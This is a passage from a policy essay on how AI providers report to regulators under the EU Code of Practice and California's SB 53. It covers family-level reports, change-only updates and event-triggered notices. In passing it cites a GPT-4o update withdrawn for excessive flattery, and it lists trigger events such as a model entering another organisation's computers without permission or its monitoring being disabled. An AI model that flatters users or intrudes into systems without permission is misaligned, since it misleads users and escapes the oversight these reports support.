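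It would be harder for Europe and California to accept each other's reports. The $20 million hospital attack is probably reportable in Europe but not in California, so a Californian report could not replace the European one in such cases. A European report would usually contain enough facts for California, but SB 53 recognises only federal rules. The second draft of the Code would have let providers reuse a report they had filed under another law, and restoring that provision would be a simple first step within the EU.

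### Reporting by company or model family

Much of what a provider writes about one model also applies to its other models. The same staff protect every model's weights, the same team responds to incidents, and a flagship and its cheaper versions may share most of their training.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, because two models may differ only by a small amount of extra training and it may be impractical to make both go through the same requirements. But the paper warns that such models will "often, but not always" behave alike, and it leaves the practical details to others. It makes the suggestion only in passing, since its subject is how to measure the cost and computing power of AI development.

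Merging reports could save many pages. Suppose a provider writes a 100-page report on each of six related models, and 70 of those pages are the same in every report. The six reports total 600 pages. A single report with the 70 shared pages and a 30-page section on each model would contain the same information in 250 pages. The Code allows this only when the provider's work on one model can't be understood without the others, and the AI Office could safely relax that condition.

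Merging reports becomes risky when the provider also shortens the 30 pages. Small models can have weaker safeguards than the flagship, and a little extra training can change how a model behaves. A provider that tests only the flagship, assuming that less capable models are safer, could miss these problems. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and the update didn't change the model's name. If OpenAI had reported only on GPT-4o's model family, that version might not have had its own page.

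Reporting by family could also make omissions harder to see. OpenAI published a separate system card for each of three models, which is how The Midas Project noticed that it had published no loss-of-control rating for any of them. A single family report with one rating, or with none, would have given outsiders less to compare. A family report should therefore include a table with a row for each model, showing its capabilities, safeguards and last test date, so that readers can easily spot missing information.

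A company can usually cover security, monitoring and who can stop a release in one report for all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies instead of models is strongest for these topics. A company-level report is also the natural place to cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

### Updates that state only what changed

Officials who read a Model Report in January do not want to reread it in July to find four new paragraphs. The Code already requires providers to list the changes when they revise their Frameworks. A provider could do the same for Model Reports by sending only the new test results, the changed safeguards and any parts of its argument that no longer hold.

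Short updates would save both sides time, but small changes can add up. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a hacking test in January, and the provider then changes it ten times, raising the success rate by two percentage points each time. The provider could truthfully call each change minor in its updates, yet after the last one the model succeeds 40% of the time. If each update compares the model with the last full report instead of the last update, readers can easily see the trend.

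Leaving something out of an update is also ambiguous. If the section on biological weapons does not appear, the provider may have run the tests again and got the same result, or it may not have run them at all. A regulator can solve this by asking for one of three labels beside each part of the earlier report:

| Label | What the provider did | What officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Gave a new result or argument | They should read the new text |
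| Retested, same result | Ran the tests on the current version | The earlier conclusion still has support |
| Not retested | Nothing, with a reason | The earlier conclusion applies to an older version |

This would take a provider perhaps an hour, and it would keep readers from mistaking an old result for a new one. If the FDA had published the summaries of stapler malfunctions with a similar explanation of what they left out, doctors would have known that the 84 public reports were only a small part of the total.

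Providers would still need to write a full report every so often, so that an official who joins the AI Office in October doesn't have to piece together the state of a model from one long document and nine short ones. For most models, it would be enough to do this once a year or whenever the provider releases a new flagship. The provider could produce the full report mostly by copying in the updates, but a person should read it all from beginning to end, because an argument that was sound in January may no longer fit the safeguards described in September.

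The public also needs to be able to follow updates. If the AI Office receives a list of changes but customers receive only an undated summary, a hospital that uses the model cannot tell whether the summary describes the current version. Publishing the date and subject of each update would fix this without revealing test details.

### Fewer scheduled reports, stronger triggers

Providers often say they would rather report when something happens than on a fixed date. A regulator could agree to require fewer periodic updates in return for faster reports on important changes.

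The earlier calculation of waiting times can show when the exchange is worth making. With six-monthly updates and a provider that recognises 80% of important changes and reports them in half a month, news of a change takes one month on average to arrive. Suppose the regulator moves to yearly updates and requires the provider to report important changes within a week:

| Share of changes the provider recognises | Average wait with yearly updates and one-week reports |
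|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 months |
| 87% | 1 month |
| 90% | 0.8 months |

The faster deadline alone leaves the regulator worse off, because the changes that the provider misses now wait six months on average instead of three. The provider has to recognise at least 87% of important changes for the regulator to be no worse off than before. In the most worrying cases, a change that nobody recognised as dangerous could go unreported for almost a year.

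A trigger is therefore stronger mainly when it leaves less to the provider's judgment. A provider has to assess whether there has been "a material change in risk", and an optimistic company may decide that nothing has changed. It is harder to argue about whether a model entered another organisation's computers without permission, whether somebody disabled its monitoring, or whether it received a tool that lets it run programs. Regulators could list such events and require a short notice for each, even if the provider thinks the risk is low. Most notices would probably be unimportant, but each would take only minutes to read.

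ARI wants developers to file confidential quarterly reports on their use of AI to do AI research, and also to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. Both requirements are modelled on American rules for listed companies. The reports would focus on things an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for work AI does by itself and the share of that work a person reviews. A developer would find it hard to explain away, for example, a fall in human review from 40% of the AI's work to 10% in a month.

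Two protections in the plan would make developers more willing to send the prompt reports. No developer would be penalized merely for a truthful disclosure, or for its own errors if it corrected them in good faith. These protections matter because a trigger depends on someone inside the company deciding to speak up. They would not protect a company from the consequences of what it had done, so a developer that had ignored months of warnings would still have a reason to stay quiet.

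ARI keeps the quarterly report because research can become more automated gradually, without any single week that looks like a material change, so dropping all scheduled updates would be risky. A regulator that wants to drop some full updates could replace each one with a signed page stating that no listed event has occurred and naming the logs staff checked and the tests they ran. An employee can complete the page in an afternoon, and would have to check for listed events before signing it.

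The AI Office could set different reporting schedules for different providers. It could start with the six-monthly updates in the Code and let an auditor compare each provider's internal records with the changes it had reported. A provider that had reported 19 out of 20 important changes could move to yearly updates, while one that had reported 12 would stay on the six-monthly schedule until its reporting improved.
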